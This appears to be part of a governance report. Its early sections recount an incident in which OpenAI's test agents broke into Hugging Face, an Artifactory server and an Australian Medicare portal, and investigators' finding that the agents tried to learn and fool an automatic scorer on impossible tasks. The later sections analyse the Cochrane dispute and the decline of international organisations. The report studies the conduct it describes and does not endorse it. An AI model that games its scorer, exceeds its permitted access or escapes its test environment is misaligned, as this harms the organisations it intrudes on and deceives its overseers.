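Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July. It brought in outside forensic specialists, told law enforcement, and told the public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It knew that an AI system had carried out the attack but not whose model it was.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to OpenAI's models.

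On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Neither company knew that OpenAI's own agents had carried it out. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates the contact to 16 July.

Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity tests and found login credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to change the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already changed two of them because its attacker had used them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

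OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that its models were responsible, and said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is true of the alert on 19 July, but that alert showed no link to Hugging Face, which the two companies found by comparing evidence. Hugging Face's public notice may not have been essential, since OpenAI would probably have called about the credentials anyway. Finding the link did, however, require good records at Hugging Face and a prompt call from OpenAI.

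Other organisations then began publishing what they knew. The Cloud Security Alliance, an association of security professionals, released its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) on 27 July, after hundreds of corporate security chiefs had reviewed it. Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline the following day. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the timeline, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face could infer this from what the agents did on its systems, but OpenAI held the records of their reasoning.

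### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let METR and Redwood Research investigate. They sent three people, who wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist, but he was under contract to METR for this work, according to METR's copy of the report. The two organisations therefore produced one joint investigation, and neither separately checked the other's conclusions.

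The investigators were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and the extra visits gave them a much larger sample. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. They estimate that the agents in this final set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

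They also received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, and they had to ask OpenAI for infrastructure data they could not retrieve themselves. METR had called for more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, this included being able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier examples.

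METR took no payment, though the team used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. This reading presumably used most of the credits. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. The investigators saw no case of the model lying to them but could not rule it out. Another company's model would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might have objected to sending it confidential transcripts.

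### What the investigators were not asked

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) mentions only the last week. The agreement listed seven questions about the models and their behaviour, one of which OpenAI had added. It excluded several subjects, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

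As a result, no outsider has publicly examined who at OpenAI knew about the warnings in May and June, or why the tests continued, so the public has only OpenAI's account. OpenAI was fairly frank and admitted that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but a company is poorly placed to judge its own managers. This is the investigation's most serious gap for anyone interested in coordination.

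OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed the investigators to publish 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report contained more than 100. The investigators said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They changed the structure, emphasis and tone themselves in response to OpenAI's comments.

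Wijk and colleagues were unusually open about the pressure that resource dependence put on them. METR needs good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They wrote that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and handling redactions, though they stood by their conclusions.

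A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* at the online forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and a law to compel companies that refused. Investigators who did not need a company's invitation would have less reason to worry about being invited back. But a voluntary arrangement put people on site nine days after OpenAI realised what had happened, and it is far from certain that a new public body could have found three qualified people that fast. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing access in advance, so that evaluators who already know a company's systems can start soon after an incident.

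### Two reports, two motives

OpenAI published its 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. OpenAI wrote that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to find or steal solutions to their test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and aimed to make it look as though they had succeeded.

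The difference affects what a developer should do next. If the agents were trying to get the answers, keeping the answers offline would remove much of the incentive. If they were trying to fool the scorer, keeping the answers offline would achieve little, and the developer should remove impossible tasks and protect the scoring system instead.

The investigators have the stronger case on the published evidence, because they explained how they sorted the agents' messages and traced the attack to an earlier effort to deceive the scorer. Their reliance on AI readers is a reason for some caution. OpenAI's report drew partly on their work, but they did not see it before publication, and confirming its claims was not part of their job. No third party was responsible for comparing the two reports, so readers had to find the disagreement themselves.

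### The Medicare portal

OpenAI found the second case while searching its old records for incidents similar to the first, the break-in at Hugging Face. In August it learned that on 18 June one of its models had read non-public statistics on a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company said the model had not reached personal health records. OpenAI's agents entered at least five Australian government websites in all.

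OpenAI had documented the Medicare entry by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on papers tabled in the Australian parliament in November. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a publicly listed address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff saw the message the next day, but the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the government's cybersecurity and AI bodies.

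OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had since learned that it was better to give people partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email.

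Some delay is understandable, because OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide by the time of the hearing. But it had called Hugging Face the same day it found the stolen credentials, when it knew much less than it knew about Medicare by mid-August. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI needed Hugging Face, which had already told the public about the attack, to cancel the credentials. It needed no such help from Services Australia, which probably made that notice easier to put off.

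The table compares these two cases with the first Artifactory flaw. For Medicare, the intervals start on 12 August, the latest date by which OpenAI could have known.

| | Artifactory flaw | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 26 June | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI discovers it or its own role | 5 July (9 days later) | 20 July (9 days later) | By 12 August (up to 55 days later) |
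| OpenAI tells the affected organisation | 6 July (1 day later) | 20 July (same day) | 10 September (at least 29 days later) |
| The public learns of it | By 28 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | Late September, from the prime minister |
| Time from event to notice | 10 days | 9 days | 84 days |

In the first two cases, an outage or an alarm prompted someone to investigate. Nothing similar happened with Medicare, so the entry went unnoticed until OpenAI searched its records. A deadline that started at discovery would have removed most of the last 29 days but none of the first 55, which depended on how closely OpenAI was watching its agents.

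Part of the delay was on the Australian side, because the government had no agreed place for an AI developer to send such a report, and a public inbox is a poor substitute. Australia belongs to the International Network, whose mission does not include passing on incident reports. The government is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A new rule would need to name a recipient as well as a deadline.

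### Irregular and UK AISI

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI also said incidents involving UK AISI and Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models, were separate from the Hugging Face incident. Irregular was also mentioned in cases at Meta and Google. This does not show that Irregular was at fault in either case, since a contractor can run a test correctly in an environment that its client has set up badly.

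Still, a contractor with several large clients has an important role in the network, even though nobody appointed it to one. If it makes a mistake in a standard test environment, it may repeat the mistake for every client. A client may have no way to foresee this common-cause failure. Google's security team, for example, can inspect Google's arrangements with a contractor but would not normally see Meta's.

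A recognised central body would be expected to warn all its members after the first failure. A contractor's duties, however, depend on its contracts, and a confidentiality clause that protects one client could prevent it from warning another. Developers could address this fairly easily by letting shared contractors report test environment faults to all their clients without naming the company where they found them. If a contractor had only two or three clients, the others might guess which company it was, but that would do less harm than a second break-in.

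Information Age notes that Anthropic's agents have also broken into other organisations' websites. In each such case, an investigator should establish early who built the test environment and who else was using it. Three incidents involving one supplier would need a different remedy from three unrelated ones, and each company could report its own incident accurately without revealing that the supplier was shared.

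UK AISI has a similar position among the overseers. It tests models from several developers, so a weakness in its test environment could let models from more than one of them escape. In August it published a report on its own test runs from July. Staying silent would have made it hard to ask companies for candour. But this was another case of an organisation reporting on its own conduct, and the International Network has no procedure for investigating its members, including UK AISI, its coordinator.

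### Which steps had an owner

Each company's security staff were responsible for monitoring their own systems and repairing the damage. Hugging Face's staff did this well. OpenAI's did it unevenly, but nobody doubted that it was their job. It was also clear who should report the Artifactory flaws and to whom, and who should change the stolen credentials.

The steps that involved more than one organisation mostly depended on goodwill. OpenAI chose when to tell Services Australia. It also chose to invite METR and Redwood, set their questions and extended their stay. It often chose well, and it disclosed a breach in Australia that might otherwise have stayed hidden. But a company with more to hide could have chosen differently at each point.

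OpenAI has since begun to assign responsibility for some of these steps. Its new protocol is meant to set severity levels that trigger escalation, identify which teams must take part, and establish who can pause a test or coordinate notices to affected parties. Kwon told the Australian hearing that the company would now notify those affected immediately. These changes are sensible and might well have stopped the tests in June, but OpenAI set the rules itself and can change them.

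OpenAI's plan for incident response does not mention warning other developers. Giving such warnings seems to be the job the Frontier Model Forum is best suited for, because its member companies fund it and have signed an information-sharing agreement. A laboratory that heard in late June that agents were using a software server to communicate and escape could have checked its own servers that week.

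OpenAI's account of the response mentions work with Hugging Face, JFrog, CrowdStrike (a security company), METR and Redwood, but not the Forum. The Forum may still have acted, since a confidential warning might not appear in a public report. But to send a warning in June, OpenAI would have had to tell its competitors that it had lost control of its own agents, before its own incident leaders had recognised the problem. Even a prompt warning would not have reached the staff who run Medicare's website, because the Forum links AI companies with one another.

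## Disputes inside a network: the case of Cochrane

The networks that oversee AI have hardly any rules for settling disputes between a member and the central body. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, had many more such rules, but it still lost more than half of its board over a dispute with one member in 2018.

Cochrane produces systematic reviews of medical research. Reviewers collect the studies on a question, judge how reliable each one is, and work out what they show together. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug prevents strokes can read one review instead of forty trials of uneven quality.

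In 2018 the network had 53 editorial groups, each responsible for reviews on one subject, such as breast cancer. It also had national and regional centres, which trained reviewers and promoted the work locally. Hilda Bastian, one of Cochrane's founders, calls the centres "self-governing principalities" on her blog, Statistically Funny (2018). They raised their own money, often from governments. Hospitals or universities employed their staff. A central British charity owned the Cochrane name, the library of reviews, the groups' websites and the software for writing reviews. About 17,000 people were full members, many of them volunteers.

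Cochrane wants only one review of each question, so reviewers who disagree have to settle on a text or publish elsewhere. This makes some conflict inevitable, but the 2018 quarrel was mostly about who could speak under the shared name, who should control the board, what a member could keep if it left, and who got the money.

### Speaking under the shared name

Peter Gøtzsche, a Danish physician, helped found Cochrane in 1993 and directed its Nordic centre in Copenhagen. He was a harsh critic of breast cancer screening, psychiatric drugs and the pharmaceutical industry. Cochrane's leaders said he was entitled to his views but objected when he seemed to express them on Cochrane's behalf.

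In January 2014 he wrote in a Danish newspaper that people would be far better off without any psychotropic drugs on the market. He began the article by mentioning his centre's research. When Danish psychiatrists asked Cochrane about his claims, it replied that they were his personal views. According to Statistically Funny, he agreed to keep his opinions separate from his Cochrane role, and the board decided to write a policy on who could speak for the organisation.

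The dispute continued despite the policy. In 2016 Gøtzsche used the centre's letterhead to complain to the European Medicines Agency about its handling of evidence on HPV vaccines, which protect against cervical cancer. Journalists asked Cochrane whether the complaint was its official position. Cochrane told him he had broken the policy, but admitted that the policy needed to be more explicit, and amended it.

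Cochrane (2018) gave later examples in its October answers to members' questions. Two physicians had complained early that year, one about a letter from Gøtzsche and the other about a report he gave as expert evidence in a criminal trial. He had written both on the centre's letterhead, and the report also carried Cochrane's slogan about "trusted evidence".

A rule against this is reasonable, since a court may give more weight to a report that seems to come from a respected organisation. But the rule is hard to apply to someone who runs a centre that also does research outside Cochrane. The board promised to clarify the policy again after expelling him, which suggests it was still unclear. As with the dismissals at OpenAI, a vague rule on outside communication made it harder for others to judge who was at fault.

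### The legal review and the vote

In June 2018 a majority of the board hired a lawyer to examine the complaints about Gøtzsche and his accusations against a senior manager. The board says the lawyer found that the manager had done nothing wrong, but it kept the report confidential. Gøtzsche claims in *Cochrane Admitted Guilt for Defamation* that the report exonerated him, and quotes the lawyer as unsure whether censuring him would be fair. Both descriptions can be accurate, because clearing the manager did not require condemning Gøtzsche.

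The other 12 board members met on 13 September. Eleven voted that Gøtzsche had broken the code of conduct for trustees, and one abstained. The board then voted six to five, with one abstention, to begin ending his membership. At least four of the five who opposed his expulsion must therefore have agreed that he had broken the code.

They objected to the penalty. Four of the five called it disproportionate and resigned from the board the next day (Gartlehner, Hammerstein and colleagues, 2018). The four wrote that board members had to defend the board's decisions in public, which they could not do in good conscience.

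Cochrane's rules then required two appointed members to step down to preserve the balance between elected and appointed seats (Verbeek, 2018, *Statement of Cochrane Work Review Group Editorial Base on recent developments*). That left six of the original 13 members. On 25 September, the six considered Gøtzsche's response and voted unanimously to expel him (Cochrane, 2018). Hawkes (2018), in *Cochrane board confirms dismissal of director at appeal*, points out that he was likely to lose because four of his supporters had left. If they had stayed, one person changing sides could have prevented his expulsion.

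The board had commissioned the investigation, reached the verdict and heard the appeal. A committee of centre directors could have given an advisory judgement, but the board says Gøtzsche bypassed the committee by bringing the dispute straight to the board. A small outside panel would have been a better judge of the appeal, and his supporters would have found its decision easier to accept.

### Enforcing the rules or suppressing dissent

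The board said it had expelled Gøtzsche for years of disruptive behaviour, not for his scientific opinions. At first it gave few details, citing other people's privacy. At the annual meeting on 17 September, Jos Verbeek, who ran Cochrane's review group on work and health, asked for concrete examples. Verbeek (2018) reports in *Update on expulsion of Peter Goetzsche* that a co-chair answered that the board was still working on that. The lack of detail encouraged speculation, and the chairs later had to tell members that nobody had alleged sexual or physical misconduct.

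Gøtzsche wrote his account, the Nordic Cochrane Centre's *A moral governance crisis* (2018), the day after the first vote. He described a "top-down authoritarian culture" in which central staff pressured member centres and the board could only accept or reject finished proposals. He also said the leadership had stalled his plan to bar anyone with financial ties to a product's maker from reviewing that product.

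He later said the expulsion was retaliation for a July 2018 article in which he and two colleagues criticised Cochrane's review of HPV vaccines. The board had hired the lawyer in June, so the article cannot have started the process, but it may have influenced the vote. Gøtzsche says that "HPV" appears 48 times in a transcript of the September meeting.

He was right that the centre was taking more control. The board told members that the idea of Cochrane as a federation of fairly autonomous bodies was "no longer tenable", and it wanted binding agreements with every institution that housed a group. In its view, outsiders would hold Cochrane responsible for anything done in its name, so the centre needed some authority over those who used the name. External and internal legitimacy conflicted here, because the controls that reassured funders annoyed members.

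In *Moral entrepreneurship, the power-knowledge nexus, and the Cochrane "crisis"* (2019), Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and colleagues argue that each account is partly valid. They trace the conflict partly to different ideas of what makes a review good. Gøtzsche's side stressed strict methods and freedom from industry influence, while most of the board also valued judgement and good relations among reviewers.

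The evidence that Gøtzsche broke rules is strong, because most of the people who opposed his expulsion voted that he had broken them. The case for expelling him is weaker, because a majority had also voted that he should resign from the board, and the board could have sought his resignation without ending his membership.

In 2025 Cochrane took down its public statements about the expulsion after Gøtzsche complained. He presents this as an admission of guilt, but the reply he quotes says that Cochrane acted "without any admission" and still considered its decision appropriate.

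### Who elects the board

Cochrane's members once elected the whole board. By 2018 they elected only seven of the 13 trustees, and the board appointed the others with the approval of the annual meeting. Gøtzsche had won his seat in early 2017 with more votes than any of the other ten candidates, after openly criticising the leadership. His supporters believed that six people had overruled the members' choice.

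The board replied that trustees of a British charity have a legal duty to the charity, not to the people who vote for them. The board was right about the law, but members who elect a critic expect him to criticise, and they may see little point in voting if his colleagues can remove him.

Cochrane's elected council consulted members and found them divided. It could not tell what the majority thought, according to Cochrane's *Report to the Governing Board*. Sixteen people started a group called Cochrane Members for Change in November and tried to win the vacant seats. Unlike the CVE board members who set up a rival foundation in 2025, they wanted to take over the existing organisation. They did not succeed in the December election.

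### What a member can take when it leaves

On 28 September, three days after the final vote, Gøtzsche wrote to withdraw the whole Nordic centre from Cochrane. The Danish health ministry reportedly responded that it would withhold its next payment until it knew whether the centre still belonged to Cochrane. He could have taken little of the centre with him, as the table shows.

| What the centre relied on | Who controlled it | What happened |
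|---|---|---|
| Cochrane name and website | Cochrane | The centre stayed in the network |
| Software for writing reviews | Cochrane, which took over the team in 2015 | The work continued |
| Annual grant of 17.8 million Danish kroner | The Danish health ministry | The grant continued |
| Staff contracts | Rigshospitalet, the hospital that housed the centre | The hospital removed Gøtzsche and his deputy took over |
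| Authorship of reviews | The individual authors | Gøtzsche could remain an author |

The hospital held that he could not direct a Cochrane centre without being a member of Cochrane. It relieved him of his duties, according to the newspaper report quoted in the online discussion *Concerns about Cochrane*. Research Professional News reported that Cochrane had already contacted the hospital about appointing a new director. In December the Danish health minister, Nørby (2018), confirmed that the grant would continue and said her ministry had no authority over staffing.

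The Nordic Cochrane Centre was formally independent, with its own funder and an employer outside Cochrane, but both made their support conditional on the Cochrane name, which only Cochrane could grant. In 2016 someone applied on the centre's behalf to register "The Nordic Cochrane Centre" as a separate European trademark. Although the application succeeded, Cochrane still insisted that no group could leave and keep the name.

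It was easier to publish a single piece of work elsewhere. In 2001, when Gøtzsche and a co-author could not agree with Cochrane's editors on a review of breast cancer screening, they published their preferred version in *The Lancet* on the day Cochrane published a shorter one. A network can limit the damage from a disagreement by letting members publish findings under their own names, as long as readers can tell whose conclusions they are.

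### Competing with members for money

Money had already strained relations between Gøtzsche and the central office. For years Cochrane paid the Nordic centre to develop its software, and by 2011 the running costs were more than $500,000 a year. When the central office took over the team and its budget in 2015, Gøtzsche asked for compensation but did not get it, and both sides involved lawyers. Bastian thinks this loss of money and autonomy helped cause the later conflict. She has disagreed with both Cochrane and Gøtzsche, but the timing supports her view, since he began campaigning for a board seat soon after the takeover.

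Then Cochrane lost its largest funder. According to Cochrane, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) confirmed in August 2021 that it would stop funding the British review groups in March 2023. Gøtzsche puts the loss at about £5.3 million a year. When the funding ended, 19 of Cochrane's 52 review groups closed, according to a *Nature* article quoted in the forum thread *News from Cochrane*.

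A reworded copy of that article, Blinking Robots' *Medical-evidence large Cochrane battles funding cuts and closures*, says the closed British groups produced about a third of Cochrane's reviews in 2022. Three people lost their jobs when the Stroke Group closed. Its former head, Peter Langhorne, feared that some important reviews would no longer get done.

Gøtzsche blames the funding loss on the leadership that expelled him. But he also writes that the funder thought the warning signs went back eight years, to about 2013. His expulsion in 2018 was therefore probably not the main cause, though it may have contributed.

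After the closures, authors could submit reviews to a central editorial service instead, so Cochrane's output did not necessarily fall by a third, but the closures did create a backlog at the service. Cochrane planned for the service to be editing every review by the end of March 2024. It said up to 20 "thematic groups" would supply subject knowledge, and its long-term plan included ten regional units to produce reviews for funders.

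Separating the people who help write a review from those who judge it makes the judgement more independent but leaves volunteers with less help. The central service does not advise authors before they submit or invite them to revise a rejected manuscript. Under the old system, rejection was a last resort and editors negotiated with authors, as they had with Gøtzsche in 2001. Volunteers can still get training and attend monthly online clinics, but these are a poor substitute for an editor who knows the subject and has worked with them for years.

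The national centre, Cochrane UK, lost its NIHR funding a year after the review groups lost theirs. Cochrane said it would look for a new funder and host, but the centre later announced on its blog, Evidently Cochrane, that it and the blog would close at the end of March 2024.

Cochrane was also creating a central fundraising team, partly because it would lose revenue by keeping its promise to make all its reviews free to read. Members asked how it would prevent groups from competing for the same grants. Cochrane said it wanted to protect groups' local funding, but that competition could sometimes be healthy. This would not reassure a group with only one grant, because a national funder may prefer to give a single grant to the famous central organisation. The central body and its members could avoid some of these conflicts by agreeing in advance which funders each will approach.

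Cochrane was still operating in 2026. That summer, the Cochrane Croatia website carried an article by Cochrane's chief executive, Karla Soares-Weiser, who argues that producing reliable evidence is no longer enough and that Cochrane also has to maintain trust. Gøtzsche wrote in 2025 that Denmark was the only funder still giving Cochrane more than £1 million a year. If he was right, Cochrane had come to depend heavily on the government whose money he had tried to take out of the network.

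### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) offers a useful way to think about such conflicts. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to argue first. The threat of leaving can make an organisation listen, but if leaving is too easy, the people who care most about quality may go before they change anything.

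Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway. Dissatisfied customers could send their goods by lorry, so the railway lost the people most likely to demand improvement. Since the government covered its losses, the railway had little reason to win them back.

The four trustees who resigned similarly drew attention to the dispute, but they also removed four critical votes from Cochrane's board before the final decision. Gøtzsche first tried to change Cochrane from within by running for the board, and tried to leave only after he had lost. Because leaving meant giving up the Cochrane name, members with serious grievances had good reason to stay and fight for control of the board, which probably made the conflict more bitter.

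Voice worked better in the reorganisation. Cochrane's first plan relied on regional units covering many subjects. In consultations that began in 2021, members said volunteers usually join because they care about a particular disease or method, and Cochrane added the thematic groups in response. It had consulted members before the plan was final, and it needed the volunteers' knowledge to produce reviews. The vote on Gøtzsche, by contrast, was held without consulting members first and did not depend on their knowledge.

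Leaving was much easier for Access Now, a digital-rights organisation that quit the Partnership on AI, the non-profit for companies and civil society, in October 2020. Access Now said that civil society's role there was shrinking and that it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes. It kept its name, staff and campaigns, and gave up little besides a place in the discussions. Its departure did not deprive the companies of anything they needed, but the Partnership lost a member willing to challenge them.

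In AI evaluation networks, too, leaving may be easier for some members than for others. METR could leave the AI Evaluator Forum and probably keep its access to Anthropic, because its reputation does not depend on the Forum. A new evaluator known mainly for following the Forum's standard would find it much harder to leave, so it would need a fair way to complain.

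## How central bodies fail and what keeps members working

Cochrane, the CVE register and MS-ISAC all survived their crises, but these examples may make central bodies look more durable than they are, because researchers tend to study organisations that still exist. Political scientists had the same problem with international organisations. Most of their theories predicted that such organisations would rarely die, and many of their case studies were about long-lived ones such as NATO.

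### How often international bodies die

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) tested that assumption in *Death of international organizations*, using data on 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist. She counted an organisation as dead if its members dissolved it, replaced it, merged it into another body or let its treaty expire, or if it had been inactive for more than ten years.

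The organisations that closed had lasted 23 years on average, and 22% of them closed within a decade of being founded. A typical organisation may last much longer, because this average leaves out those still operating. Of the 24 organisations founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015.

Members replaced 61 of the defunct organisations with successors and merged 40 into other bodies, so another body took over at least part of the work in 46% of cases. Technical organisations were especially likely to be replaced or merged, probably because states still needed the common standards they had maintained. But 48 organisations gradually stopped operating without anyone deciding to close them.

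Larger organisations also seem more likely to survive. Of the 47 organisations that existed when the First World War began, 16 did not survive the war and the decade after it. The survivors had an average of 14 members in 1914, while the others had an average of seven. Recruiting more members may not protect an organisation, though, because successful organisations attract members anyway. Major organisations also die, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 that have done so since 1815.

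A later article, *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020), found that outside shocks such as wars and depressions were a leading immediate cause of death, and that new, small and weakly centralised bodies were the most likely to die from them. Technical bodies had a much lower death rate than others around the First World War (11% compared with 46%), but a slightly higher one in the Great Depression (29% compared with 24%). The number of bodies is small, but the results suggest that a technical body that avoids political conflict can still run out of money.

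### Active, dead or "zombie"

A count of deaths misses organisations that exist but achieve very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, looked for these among 70 international organisations that promote free trade between their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. She classified an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as a standard economic model predicted from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. She called it a zombie if it was still active but its members traded less than predicted, and dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* left it out or listed it as inactive.

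Gray classed about 52% of organisations as alive, 38% as zombies and 10% as dead. These percentages combine many years, and an organisation could move from one category to another. This helps explain why Gray found so few deaths compared with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni. An organisation that worked for 30 years before it collapsed would add 30 living years to Gray's figures but count only as dead in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's.

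Trade is only a rough test of an organisation's usefulness. ECOWAS, a group of West African countries, for example, did little for trade but became an effective peacekeeper. An AI network would need a different test, such as how often its members' joint work changed a decision about a model, but nobody has collected that information.

### How far AI networks resemble treaty bodies

None of the main AI networks would have qualified for either study. The International Network has no treaty or permanent secretariat, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum and the AI Evaluator Forum are not states.

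The difference could make AI networks either more or less durable. A treaty takes years to negotiate, and governments then build offices and laws around it, which gives them a reason to keep it. An informal network can fall apart when three officials change jobs. But it costs so little to run that it can continue for years on a few video calls, and nobody has to close it formally. Zombies may therefore be even more common among informal networks than among the trade bodies Gray studied.

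The International Network is small and young, like the treaty bodies that failed most often, but its work is technical, which should help. The closest historical match may be the International Secretariat for the Unification of Pharmacological Terms, founded in 1902 to standardise the names of drugs. It had nine members when war broke out in 1914. The war limited travel and funding, and the work soon stopped. Others resumed it between the wars, but no organisation took it on permanently until the World Health Organization did, after 1948. Even a two-year gap would be too long for AI evaluators, because developers replace their models within months.

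The 39% figure is therefore a poor forecast for AI networks. The ways treaty bodies decline are more useful, since many of them do not depend on having a treaty.

### Six kinds of failure

A central body can fail its members long before it closes. The table lists six ways this can happen, with a provision that would help in each case.

| Failure | Early sign | Effect on members | Provision | Cost of the provision |
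|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of money | The main contract is about to expire and nobody has signed a renewal | Shared services stop, and members paid by the centre lose income | Reserves and staggered grants | Idle money and more grant applications |
| Loss of leaders or staff | Vacancies, acting directors, short stays | Requests go unanswered and members have to rebuild relationships | Rotating secretariat | Slow handovers and some weak hosts |
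| Control by a funder or government | Reports wait for outside clearance | Members cannot tell what the centre has left out | Recognition of each other's results | One member's mistake can spread to all |
| Inactivity while formally alive | Fewer meetings and publications than in the past | Members wait, and nobody starts a replacement | Named successor | The successor has to stay ready |
| Breakaway and duplication | Members build parallel registers | Members do the same work twice and get conflicting answers | Copied records with open licences | Leaving becomes easier |
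| Loss of trust | Members ask for documents and do not get them | Members keep findings to themselves | Published minutes and budgets | Less frank discussion |

One failure often leads to another. Gray describes how member states stop paying their dues and send fewer, more junior delegates, until the organisation cannot hire staff or hold meetings worth attending. A drop in delegates' seniority is therefore a useful early sign of decline, and anyone with the attendance lists can check for it.

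### Keeping money and staff

Staggering grants so that they end in different years limits how much income a central body can lose at once. For example, a body funded by three equal three-year grants could lose its whole income if all three end in the same month, but no more than a third is at risk each time if they end in successive years.

Staggering grants also makes a reserve last longer. A reserve of £900,000 would keep the body going for six months if it lost all its funding, but for 18 months if it lost only one grant worth £600,000 a year. However, the reserve ties up money that could have paid for a good deal of testing, and staggering means the director has to write a renewal application every year. It also gives little protection against a crisis that makes every funder cut back at once.

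Having its own income also helps a central body. The European commission that kept the Danube open to shipping collected dues from passing ships and could borrow from private lenders. It was one of only three regional European organisations to survive the First World War, although Eilstrup-Sangiovanni credits its authority and practical expertise more than its income. A central body for AI could charge for services such as storing confidential test records, but it would then have to please its customers.

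A central body can lose its staff gradually, over years. Gray quotes a 2012 report on CARICOM, an organisation of Caribbean countries, whose secretariat was struggling to fill senior posts. Young recruits stayed only long enough to improve their CVs, while many of the committed people at the top were past retirement age. Part of the problem was the secretariat's location in Georgetown, Guyana, which had become poor and violent since CARICOM's founding.

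Gray found a similar pattern across her sample. Organisations were less likely to be active if their headquarters were in cities where American government employees received more hardship pay, which she used as a rough measure of how hard it was to attract good staff. A central body for AI would more likely lose people to the salaries at AI companies than to an unpleasant location. *Are international organisations in decline* (Debre, 2022) notes that staff at some international organisations have been given more work without more colleagues, and this may also happen at a central body for AI.

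With a rotating secretariat, members take turns running the central office, perhaps for two years each. The next host's staff could work alongside the current host's staff for the last three months of each term. After three terms, people at three organisations would know how to keep the records and organise a joint test, so a wave of resignations at one of them would do less damage.

A rotation stops if the next host refuses. In 1994 Libya declined to take over the presidency of the Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African countries, and the members did not meet in full again until 2012. A rule passing the job to the next willing member after 30 days would have removed that obstacle, though not the conflicts between members.

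### When someone controls the centre or it goes quiet

A government that controls a centre can stop it from publishing reports, as the White House did with CAISSI. The other members then have nothing to check, so the government does not need to falsify the reports.

Members would depend less on the central body if they had already agreed to recognise each other's results. Each member would publish its method, the model version and its test records, and the others would accept the result without waiting for the central body's approval. If Singapore's institute found a weakness, Canada's could act on it the same day. But the agreement could not stop a government from silencing its own institute.

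One institute could make a mistake and nine others repeat it, so members should rerun a random sample of each other's tests. The network would also need entry requirements and a way to suspend a member. If it had to recognise every organisation that called itself an evaluator, an AI developer could use a friendly report to dispute a critical one. Governments can do this with reports from election observers. Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024), in *Zombies Ahead*, argue that some autocratic powers promote low-quality observers, and that countries with ties to those powers are more likely to host them.

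Inactivity is harder to spot because there may be no single event that marks it. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, recommends comparing an organisation's current meetings and activities with its past ones. The International Network has published no joint test since July 2025, but it completed its first guidance a year later. Gray counts a change in the kind of output as possible adaptation, so the network does not yet look like a zombie. Another year without tests or new guidance would be a worse sign.

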